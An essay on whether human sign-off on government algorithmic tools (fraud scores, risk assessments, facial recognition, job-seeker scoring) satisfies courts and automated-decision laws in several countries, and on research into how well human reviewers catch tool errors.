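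In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Smith let the teachers' claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. He rejected their other main arguments, including that the model was irrational, because the Constitution allows a public employer to use a fairly crude measure. The district settled before trial, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify, and paid the union's legal costs.

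Loomis had complained about the same kind of secrecy and lost. The Wisconsin court thought it enough that he could check the inputs, whereas Smith wanted teachers to be able to check the calculation. The rulings differ partly because the scores were used differently. Horne said the COMPAS score had not affected the sentence, while Houston had made its scores a reason for ending teachers' employment. Even so, the Houston reasoning seems better. A defendant who confirms that the list of his previous arrests is correct still can't know whether the software added them up properly, or whether the total predicts anything.

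### Prison tools and police cameras

The Supreme Court of Canada dealt with untested predictions in *Ewert v Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, challenged five psychological and statistical tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Psychologists applied these tools, which were structured assessments rather than modern AI, and staff considered the results alongside other information when deciding matters such as an inmate's security level. Ewert argued that the makers had developed and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people, and that nobody had shown they worked for Indigenous inmates.

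A statute required the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it used about offenders was accurate. The service argued that this covered facts in the file, not the results of psychological tests. The majority disagreed and found that the service had broken the statute, because it had known about the concerns since 2000 but kept using the tools and did no research into whether they were valid for Indigenous inmates.

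The professional judgment of the service's staff did not satisfy the court, because even a psychologist who applies the test carefully cannot tell from one inmate's file whether the test works for people like him. But Ewert's constitutional claims failed. His equality claim failed because he had not proved that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous inmates, which was hard to prove when the service had not done the research. The court declared that the service had broken the law, but it did not reopen the decisions about Ewert.

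In England and Wales, the civil liberties campaigner Ed Bridges did not have to prove bias in his court challenge to South Wales Police's use of facial recognition. The police used cameras to scan people's faces in public places and compare them with a watchlist. When the software reported a possible match, an operator compared the two images, and a police officer decided whether to approach the person. Bridges had probably passed the cameras twice in Cardiff, once while shopping and once at a protest, but nobody had stopped him.

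One of the claimant's arguments in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) was that the police's use of facial recognition software breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies in Great Britain to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The police had never investigated whether the software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities. The lower court was partly reassured that no one would be stopped on the software's match alone, but the Court of Appeal gave two reasons why the human check did not meet the duty. First, the duty governs the process a public body must follow before and while it uses the tool, so having a person check each match does not replace that investigation. Second, people also make mistakes, especially when identifying strangers.

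The supplier had refused to disclose its training data for commercial reasons. The judges found this understandable, but held that it did not excuse the police from a duty they could not delegate. They found that the police had not done enough to learn whether the software was biased, though they did not find that it was.

Bridges also won on privacy, partly because the rules left individual officers too much freedom to decide who went on the watchlist and where the cameras went. More human discretion would have made that problem worse. The police's data protection assessment was also defective. The court granted a declaration but no damages.

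### What a careful review can put right

The woman whose benefit stopped after a fraud score of 87 could rely on all of these rulings. The hour the caseworker spent on her file helps the agency argue that the caseworker exercised discretion. The reasons for the decision might also be adequate if the caseworker wrote down why the payment records looked suspicious and why nothing in the file explained them.

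The hour of review does less to help her contest the data. She could have spotted at once that the date of birth belonged to someone else, but only if the agency had shown her the records. An unanswered phone call is a poor substitute for that. If the agency lets its staff disclose what the tool used, a careful caseworker can fix this by sending her the evidence before deciding, so the quality of the review still matters.

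A caseworker's work on one file can't show that the software matches people correctly in general, so the manager who bought it has to arrange the tests. The manager also has to test for discrimination. Software that confuses people with the same name will make more mistakes in communities where many families share a few surnames, and a caseworker who sees one file at a time is unlikely to notice. In Britain, the woman could rely on *Bridges* to argue that the agency should have looked into this before it used the tool. In the United States, she would usually have to prove intentional discrimination to win on constitutional equality grounds, which is much harder if the pattern is unintended.

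These arguments need a legal basis, and inaccuracy is not a ground of review everywhere. Ewert could rely on a statute that required accurate information. The Idaho recipients and the Houston teachers relied on due process, which protects a person's benefits or job only where the law gives them a sufficient claim to it. A visa applicant outside Canada has no right to enter the country, and the court in *Haghshenas* treated the fairness owed to such a person as minimal. Reading the Canadian visa cases as general approval for decision-support tools is therefore risky, because someone about to lose an existing benefit can ask a court for much more procedural fairness.

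### Can a court find out how the official decided?

Agencies have a stronger argument for deference than the signature itself, which is that courts rarely examine how an official thought through a decision, and have good reasons not to. In 1936 the US Supreme Court held that the official who decides a case must personally consider the evidence, although assistants may sift and summarise it. When the same dispute, over livestock traders' fees in Kansas City, came back in 1941, the court said that nobody should have questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had studied the file. It compared him to a judge, whom the losing side cannot cross-examine about a judgment. A later ruling allows such questions where there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

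Canadian courts similarly presume that an official has considered all the evidence. In *Mehrara*, Battista defended this presumption as efficient, because officials would otherwise have to discuss every document in every decision. He thought a good claim could still succeed. If the reasons ignore an important piece of evidence, an applicant can cite the omission to show that the official overlooked it.

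On this view, courts should treat an official who used software the same as one who read a colleague's memo. If a court may not ask how long the Secretary spent on the memo, it should not ask how long a caseworker looked at the software's score.

Software leaves records that earlier officials did not. A log may show when the caseworker opened the file, which documents appeared on the screen and whether anyone changed the draft. A saved prompt shows what an official asked a chatbot, and the humanities grants ruling relied heavily on such material. Obtaining these records does not require the official to testify. In Mehrara's case, a log could have settled how long the officer spent on her file. Her lawyers tried to calculate how little time that could have been, but Battista dismissed their figures as untested assumptions.

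In the United States, agencies can claim a privilege for material that reveals how officials deliberated, and they will probably argue that it covers prompts and drafts. Relevance is another obstacle to obtaining such records. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* explains that Battista considered an officer's working notes only marginally relevant because they record passing thoughts, not the reasons for the decision. The article sums up how much an applicant is entitled to know about the technology as "not much at all". Logs can also mislead, since a short viewing time may mean that the caseworker printed the file or had a simple case, and a long one may mean that the file was left open over lunch.

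The records may not exist either. The immigration department did not keep some material that Chinook generated. Battista decided he did not need it in Mehrara's case but, as Karas and Asadi note, cautioned that systematic deletion may not be best practice, particularly where the tool displays risk indicators.

The case for looking at logs is strongest when they show that no review took place. If the caseworker never opened the file, there was no thought process for the court to protect, and the only question is what the caseworker did. The 1936 ruling already requires the person who decides to consider the evidence, and checking a log is far less intrusive than cross-examination. Where the log shows that the official read the file and changed the draft, the traditional argument for deference remains convincing, because a judge could only guess whether eight minutes were enough.

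Even a complete log of the official's clicks does not show all of the tool's influence. Canadian immigration lawyer Bellissimo (2026) objects to the claim that these systems merely assist, because risk indicators, summaries and refusal templates shape what the officer sees. An officer might spend an hour on a summary that omits the decisive document. A court needs to know what the tool displayed and what it left out to detect that omission.

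Caputo proposes changes to American law that would help with this. An agency would have to add to the record a dossier on each AI system it used, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Courts would then defer to an agency because it had audited the tool against set standards, and no longer simply because it claimed expertise. This moves the court's attention from the official to the tool, which fits *Ewert* and *Bridges* better than *Haghshenas*. The dossier would not show whether a caseworker had read a particular file, so a court would still sometimes need the log.

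An American court may soon have to deal with some of these questions. In August, Robles (2026) reported in *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* that a company had sued over a $450 million contract, alleging that the Army had inappropriately used AI to award it. The Defense Department increasingly uses AI to evaluate bids, which it classes as a "high-impact" use. The allegation is unproven, and no court appears to have ruled on it as of early December 2026.

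Contract disputes are a promising place to test whether a sign-off satisfies a court. Federal procurement rules have traditionally let the official who selects the winner use other people's analysis, but have required the official to exercise independent judgment. The government normally has to produce the record of the evaluation, and the losing company, unlike most benefit claimants or visa applicants, often has the money and expertise to study it. If the company can show that evaluators copied a tool's findings about its bid, and that those findings were wrong, the court will have to decide whether the official who signed exercised independent judgment.

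## Does human review take a tool outside the rules on automated decisions?

Several governments have rules for automated decisions that require agencies to inform people, test the software or offer a review of the decision. Many of these rules apply only if no human is meaningfully involved, or only if the software's output drives the decision. An official's sign-off can therefore determine whether an agency has these duties, whereas in judicial review it is only one argument among several. This gives agencies a reason to call their software "decision support" and point to a reviewer. Whether doing so takes a tool outside a rule depends on how the rule defines its scope.

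### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the European rule to a French law of January 1978 that barred courts from assessing a person's behaviour solely by automated processing. An EU directive extended the idea in 1995, and the rule is now Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. If all three conditions hold, the GDPR forbids the decision unless it is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or an EU or national law authorises it and contains safeguards. A public body will usually need such a law, because people rarely have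 a contract with a benefits agency and can't easily refuse consent to one.

In guidelines from 2017, Europe's data protection authorities said that a token human review does not take a decision outside Article 22, implying that a genuine review does. An agency could therefore use any scoring tool as long as a caseworker did some real work on each file.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender turned her down, a woman wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

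The court disagreed. It interpreted "decision" broadly and held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. It did not matter that the lender formally made the final decision, even if it had staff to consider the application.

The judges worried that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The judges also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies whether or not the person invokes it.

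The ruling leaves two difficulties for public bodies. First, the court did not define "strongly", and its only benchmark was "almost every case". Second, the gap that worried the judges arises most clearly between two organisations, so an agency that calculates its own scores could argue that it has no such gap because it can explain both the score and the decision. Austria's courts had to deal with that situation.

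If a decision falls within Article 22, the person is entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind it. As Rijo explains, the CJEU held in February 2025 that this means the procedure and principles actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which decides what to disclose. This rule would have been useful to the defendant in *Loomis* and the teachers in Houston.

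### The Austrian job-seeker score

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing software called AMAS in 2016 to estimate job seekers' chances of finding work. AMAS used data such as age group, sex, education, health impairments, caring duties and the local labour market. It calculated the chance that a person would be employed for a certain number of days within a set period, and sorted people into groups with high, medium or low prospects. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that people in the lowest group could use 90–95% of the support on offer, but not expensive specialised training.

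AMAS did not account for motivation, addiction, debt or housing. An adviser was supposed to discuss these with the job seeker, use the score as a starting point and make the final decision on the group. If the job seeker disagreed, the adviser had to record the disagreement.

In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned AMAS from 1 January 2021, the day advisers would have had to start using it, unless the AMS found a proper legal basis by then. The authority accepted that advisers made the final decision, but this rested only on internal guidelines, which it considered unenforceable. It feared that advisers with shorter appointments would routinely adopt the score. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December. It thought the guidelines, the training and the adviser's final say put AMAS outside Article 22.

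Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) waited for the SCHUFA ruling and overturned the lower court's judgment two weeks later. In *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), it held that the adviser's final say did not by itself take the score outside Article 22, because the lender in SCHUFA had the final say too. The court reasoned that a separation between score and decision might be purely formal. It applied the SCHUFA reasoning even though the AMS both calculated the score and made the decision.

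The judges also distinguished between relying on the score alone and letting it decide the outcome, which agencies tend to treat as the same thing. Training and guidelines might show that advisers did not rely on the score alone, but the score could still be decisive, and it would then itself be the automated decision. For example, an adviser might weigh everything the job seeker said and still let the score determine the outcome. The lower court had not established what else the advisers considered or how much weight they gave it, so it had to hear the case again.

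The Verwaltungsgerichtshof also found that the employment service's statute described its tasks clearly enough to let it process the data, including some health data. However, it found nothing in the statute authorising an automated decision. An agency with broad powers to use data can therefore be entitled to calculate a score and still be forbidden to make decisions automatically from it.

The Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again on 1 September 2025. According to PPC Land, it found that the advisers' role was substantive for several reasons:

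- An adviser always interviewed the job seeker before assessing their prospects.
- Advisers were trained to notice what the software left out, and had to depart from its result where their own assessment differed.
- The software could not overwrite an adviser's correction.
- Advisers could see an explanation of each result, and a specialist in each office could check a doubtful one.
- Managers tracked how often advisers changed results, so that they could step in if someone accepted everything.

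The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt a computer's recommendation. The court replied that nothing indicated the AMS's advisers would do so despite their instructions and the controls.

The list is a useful model for other agencies, but most of it describes what advisers were supposed to do. The AMS had run a pilot since late 2018 and never introduced the compulsory system, so the court was largely judging a design. The most informative figure would have been how often advisers changed the group. If they changed it in one case out of a hundred, the score would look decisive by the standard in SCHUFA, regardless of how advisers were trained. A low figure could also mean that the score was usually right, so someone would have to check a sample of the unchanged cases.

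Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the authority could still try an extraordinary one. No later ruling appears to have followed. The AMS gained little from winning, because it had been obliged to delete all the AMAS data and the project is over, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

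Suppose the woman with the fraud score of 87 lived in Austria. If almost every score above the supervisor's threshold of 80 led to a suspension, she could argue that the score was the decision, even if her caseworker had spent an hour on the file. But to prove it she would need figures on other claimants, which only the agency has.

### The UK's replacement for Article 22

The UK kept its own copy of Article 22 after leaving the EU. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision resulted from profiling, which means using software to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or health.

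The rule used to ban the decisions it covers, with a few exceptions, but now generally permits them with safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Article 22B keeps tight limits on decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information on health or ethnicity. Article 22D lets ministers adjust some of the rules.

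An agency with a genuine reviewer does not have to provide any of these safeguards. This is sensible if the reviewer has already done what the safeguards are meant to achieve. But if the agency classes a superficial review as meaningful, the woman has not had her case properly considered and is not told that she can ask for someone to do so.

The British test also differs from the one in SCHUFA because it depends on the human's part in taking the decision rather than on the weight given to the score. If a caseworker spends an hour on the file and then follows the score, that review probably satisfies the British test, but the score may still be decisive under EU law. British courts can take SCHUFA into account but are not bound by it, because the CJEU ruled after the UK had left the EU.

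Sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, also fully in force since 5 February 2026, set parallel rules for police and other law enforcement bodies. These rules use the same definition of a solely automated decision but cover only decisions with an adverse effect. A solely automated decision may rely on sensitive data only with the person's explicit consent or where the law requires or authorises the decision.

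The police can also set aside the usual safeguards where, for example, warning a suspect would damage an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The suspect may never know about this, so the quality of the reconsideration depends on the police.

Both sets of rules let ministers specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful human involvement. A government could use that power to exclude hurried reviews or to declare that a certain kind of sign-off is enough.

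### The regulator's draft guidance

The statute does not define "meaningful", so much depends on the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. The chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026), on automated decision-making (ADM), lists what the ICO expects of the human reviewer. The reviewer should look at the decision early enough to affect the outcome, and should have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should also be trained to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and should take into account the data used to make the decision.

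The ICO expects human review of every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The review must come before the decision takes effect. Designing the system or merely entering data does not count as involvement. The organisation should record what the reviewer did.

The caseworker who approved the suspension in ten seconds would fail these criteria. The supervisor's choice of 80 as the threshold would not meet them either, because the supervisor made it long before anyone looked at the woman's case. The careful caseworker meets most of the criteria but might fail the one on training, since few caseworkers are likely to know how a supplier's model turns payment records into a score. The regulator also warns that profiling can be so complex that reviewers struggle to explain or challenge the result.

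Some other tools are much easier to review. In one of the regulator's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a personnel manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The regulator counts this as meaningful involvement. The manager can read the arrival times and see at once whether the flag is right, but a fraud score of 87 gives the caseworker nothing comparable to check.

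The guidance was still not final in mid-November 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November the regulator described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" in the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on advertising.

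The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is due to follow and will draw on the guidance. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the regulator was still gathering evidence for the code in the autumn. Until the code is in place, an agency can treat the criteria as a good indication of what the regulator will look for, but not as settled law.

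Research by the regulator, the ICO, suggests that organisations often misjudge whether their systems fall under the rules on automated decisions. In its draft assessment of the guidance, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO notes that many organisations class their systems as "decision support". It infers that reported use of automated decisions is low (1% of UK businesses in 2024) because many systems keep some human involvement.

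The regulator also published a report on recruitment the same day. According to a summary on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, many of the more than 30 employers covered described their tools as decision support, but the evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement in practice.

The employers took part voluntarily, and hiring differs from paying benefits, so the finding does not show how public bodies behave. It does show that a label is poor evidence of what happens in practice. By November 2025 the UK government's transparency register listed more than 100 tools, including risk scoring for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The register has a wider scope than Article 22A because central government bodies must publish details of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, even when a human makes the decision.

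### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its strictest duties for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" uses. These include deciding who can receive or keep essential public benefits and who must repay them, and many uses in policing, migration and the courts. Developers must test and document these systems, and public bodies that use them must, among other duties, assign competent people to oversee them.

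Article 6(3) exempts a system on the high-risk list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision's outcome. The exemption covers four situations. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents. It may improve work a human has already finished, such as by polishing the wording of a letter. It may look for departures from earlier patterns of decisions, as long as it does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Or it may prepare material for an assessment, such as by indexing files.

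A system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, so the exemption cannot apply to it. A fraud score about a named claimant is almost certainly profiling, because it evaluates her behaviour or reliability, and human review would not exempt it. The same would be true of AMAS, because the Verwaltungsgerichtshof had no doubt that it was profiling, and the AI Act uses the GDPR's definition.

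A supplier might argue that a fraud score is not on the list because it only gives investigators a lead and doesn't evaluate eligibility. That argument would be hard to maintain if a high score usually leads straight to a suspension. The developer makes the first assessment of whether the exemption applies and must document it, so an agency that buys software may start from a classification made by a company that wants to sell the product.

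These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring existing systems into line.

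Each member state decides whether and to what extent public authorities can be fined for breaking the high-risk rules, so the same fraud-scoring tool could expose an agency to a fine in one country and only to corrective orders in another. A private company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### "High-impact" AI in US federal agencies

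The US government has no counterpart to Article 22 that covers all its agencies. The nearest equivalent is Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's budget office issued in April 2025. It requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning a system whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The safeguards include an impact assessment, staff training and a chance for affected people to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive them.

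The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used human review to keep several tools out of the high-impact category. Froude (2026) examined the department's inventory of AI uses in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*. The memorandum presumed these tools were high-impact, but DHS classified them otherwise because it did not fully rely on their output when it acted. Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, argues that this exploits a loophole.

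Her main example is the surveillance towers that the company Anduril built along the border. The software scans camera images, estimates whether an object is likely to be a person and alerts border agents. DHS regards the tool as low-impact because it only reports that an object is present. Froude replies that the agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go.

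Her argument goes too far in claiming that people cannot act independently of an AI output once they have seen it. If that were true, almost every tool would be a principal basis for the action that follows, and the word "principal" would exclude almost nothing. DHS can also fairly say that an agent who reaches the spot sees who is there before arresting anyone, so the alert may not be a principal basis for the arrest.

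But the decision to send agents there is a separate action. Nobody would have gone to that spot without the alert, and an encounter with armed officers can itself have a significant effect. DHS also seems to have applied the wrong test. The memorandum refers to "a" principal basis, which allows for more than one. An agency can rely heavily on an output without relying on it fully, so a human's part in the decision doesn't determine the classification.

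The federal inventory counts uses of AI as high-impact only if the agencies themselves gave them that label. The memorandum is an internal instruction, so someone stopped at the border because of an alert has no obvious way to make a court correct the label, though they may be able to challenge the stop itself.

### Canada, New York and Australia

Human review does not take a tool outside Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a policy that has bound most federal departments since 2019. The directive covers any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of a human decision-maker. The department must complete an impact assessment, which places the system on one of four levels. At the two higher levels, a human must make the final decision.

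That wording also applies whether or not the tool uses AI. The immigration department's Chinook software would therefore not fall outside the directive merely because, as the department argues, it contains no AI. An agency can still argue that a tool only displays information and does not assist anyone's judgment, but this is a narrower argument than arguing that an officer signed the decision.

A New York law signed in December 2024 took a similar approach. As passed, it covered software that state agencies use to automate, support or replace human decisions. In areas such as public benefits, agencies could use this software only under continuing review by trained people with the power to change the result. Human review was therefore a condition for using the software and did not exempt it from the law. Amendments in early 2025 reworked much of the law around disclosure, including an inventory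 of the state's AI systems, so the original wording can't be relied on for agencies' current duties.

Australia has promised a general framework for automated decisions by government, following the royal commission on Robodebt, and consulted on it in late 2024. From 10 December 2026, federal agencies and many companies must disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in a computer program that makes a decision, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making one, if the decision could significantly affect someone. A fraud score that a caseworker consults would probably qualify. The disclosure can be general, so the woman would learn that the agency uses such software but not that her score was 87.

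Human involvement can take a decision outside Britain's rules on automated decisions, while Canada's rules apply even when a human is involved. The EU's rules fall between the two.

| Rule | What brings a tool within it | Effect of a human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The output decides alone, or the later decision-maker draws strongly on it | Takes the tool outside only if the output is not decisive |
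| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Takes the decision outside if the involvement is meaningful |
| UK law enforcement, sections 50A–50D | The same, but the effect must be adverse | The same; a later human review can also replace the usual safeguards |
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | The use is on the list and no exemption applies | May support an exemption, but never for a tool that profiles people |
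| US Memorandum M-25-21 | The output is a principal basis for a decision or action with significant effects | Disputed; DHS relies on it to avoid the label |
| Canada's directive | Technology assists or replaces human judgment | Does not affect coverage; compulsory at the higher levels |
| New York law, as passed in 2024 | Software automates, supports or replaces a human decision | A condition for using the tool in areas such as benefits |
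| Australian privacy duty, from 10 December 2026 | A program makes a significant decision or contributes substantially and directly to one | Does not by itself remove the duty |

### Enforcement against public bodies

Regulators have rarely enforced these rules against public bodies. The Austrian ban is the clearest example under Article 22, and the regulator lost in the end. It could not have fined the AMS anyway, because the GDPR lets each member state decide whether its public authorities can be fined, and Austria, like Germany, has largely exempted them. The Dutch regulator fined the tax authority for unlawful and discriminatory use of data in handling childcare benefits, but not under Article 22.

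Regulators have, however, fined companies over automated decisions. In September 2025, Hamburg's regulator announced a fine against a company that had let algorithms make decisions without human intervention and had not properly informed the people affected. ADVANT Beiten's *Datenschutz Ticker Oktober 2025* (2025) adds that the regulator reduced the fine because the company had cooperated. Rijo's article on automated decisions also links Article 22 to an €825 million fine on Uber.

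As of early December 2026, no penalty against a UK public body under Articles 22A to 22D or sections 50A to 50D appears to have become public, but these provisions are only ten months old. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so no authority can yet enforce them against an agency. M-25-21 and the Canadian directive are internal policies without fines, and DHS's classifications do not seem to have led to any public sanction.

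An agency in the EU should still be careful about relying on its reviewers. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the prohibition applies even if nobody complains. If a court later finds that a score was decisive and that no law authorised it, the agency will have acted unlawfully towards everyone whose case the score decided, each of whom may have grounds to challenge the result.

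## How well do human reviewers catch a tool's errors?

An agency that relies on its reviewers assumes they will notice when the tool is wrong. Researchers have tested this assumption on benefits advisers, child protection workers, bail judges and others, with conflicting results. Some people followed wrong advice on questions they could have answered correctly alone. Others went against the tool in half of their cases, often without improving on it. Staff who combined a score with information the software did not have got the best results.

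### People who followed wrong advice

The experiment closest to the invented benefits case took place in Los Angeles in 2025. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps, the US programme that helps people on low incomes buy food. The caseworkers worked for nonprofits that help people apply and did not decide claims themselves. A control group of 31 answered alone and got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance, which let them control how many were wrong.

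On average, the chatbot helped. Caseworkers who saw suggestions that were at least 96% accurate scored 27 percentage points higher than the control group, and even the worst chatbots, which were 53–73% accurate, added 8 points. But reviewers are there to catch the tool's errors, and wrong suggestions lowered caseworkers' accuracy by about 18 points, from the control group's 38% on the same questions. On easy questions, which three-quarters of the control group got right, accuracy fell by about two-thirds, though there were only four such questions.

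The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one, and their estimates of its accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy. They also rejected a lot of correct advice, answering only 65% of the hard questions correctly even when every suggestion was right.

The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, which made errors harder to catch than in an office, but participants also had no queue of claimants waiting. More than a third failed an attention test. The researchers kept them in the main results because caseworkers also have competing demands on their attention at work.

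*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) found that, in clear-cut cases, community health workers in India followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct answers but also 58.7% of its wrong ones.

Discrimination may be even harder for a reviewer to catch. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether it was biased or not. Although they rejected almost half of the advice, this does not protect anyone from a biased tool if reviewers reject fair and biased advice equally often. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. The study supports the Court of Appeal's view in *Bridges* that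 checking each match does not replace testing the software.

In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three Dutch experiments on the related question of whether people trust an algorithm more than a human expert who gives the same advice. Participants did not trust the algorithm more. In one experiment, though, they followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, which the researchers called "selective adherence". The pattern did not reappear among 1,345 civil servants. The researchers suspected that a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination.

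In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued from older evidence that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies therefore give a false sense of security and help agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for faulty tools. Green would require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts a tool.

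### People who corrected the tool

An agency in a large Colorado county could probably meet Green's demand. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied the agency's teams of about five social workers, who decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, whether a team could see a family's score was random. The score ran from 1 to 20 and reflected how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. Staff did not have to use it, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

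The trial covered 4,681 children. Those whose scores were available to the teams had 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated about the same share of families with or without scores. The teams did not just investigate the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score, which summarised a family's history, let them concentrate on the new report, which the software did not use.

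Grimon and Mills estimate that staff using the score did better than the score alone would have. This estimate is less certain than the main result because, for legal and practical reasons, the software never decided cases by itself. A broader measure of harm to children also improved, but the improvement was only just statistically significant.

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had a similar score when they answered calls about children. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied what happened when a fault made the software miscalculate some inputs and show wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to go against it. *The State of AI Ethics Report* (October 2020) explains that they were free to disagree and could look up the correct family history in the county's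 records. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises later research in the county, which found that staff also reduced a racial disparity. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went forward was 9% with staff judgment, compared with 20% for the algorithm alone.

Frequent disagreement with a tool does not show that bail judges are good at correcting its errors. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, which predicts missed court dates and new crimes. Seeing the tool's recommendation made the judge agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often but did not make the decisions more accurate. The judge still went against the recommendation in about a quarter of cases. Following it every time would probably have been worse,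 because the tool recommended cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 cases in Utah that judges decided from paper files. Judges who saw the same tool's recommendation departed from it even more often, about 52% of the time, mostly by imposing cash bail when the tool favoured release.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured whether judges improve bail decisions by overriding an algorithm. When overriding it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information it lacked and reacted less to striking events.

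Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on judges and risk tools and found at most modest effects and no sign of over-reliance so far. This offers a benefits agency only limited reassurance, because a judge has far more independence than a caseworker with a daily target, and a judge's status doesn't depend on agreeing with a supervisor.

### Why some reviewers do better

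Independent information probably matters most in catching a tool's errors. The Colorado teams had the new report and the Allegheny staff had the correct records, while the caseworkers in Los Angeles had only their memory and the chatbot. A tool can also give reviewers what they need to check it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether cases met the requirements for judgment against a defendant who had not responded. An assistant that gave them citations made them 5.3 percentage points more accurate and saved 24–34% of their time. A fraud-scoring tool could likewise show the caseworker the two records it had matched.

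The order of work also matters. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes experiments in which people judged a legal case before or after seeing an AI's assessment. When the AI was wrong, those who had judged first gave judgments closer to what the testimony supported. In the Colorado trial, the team likewise heard the whole report read aloud before anyone looked up the score.

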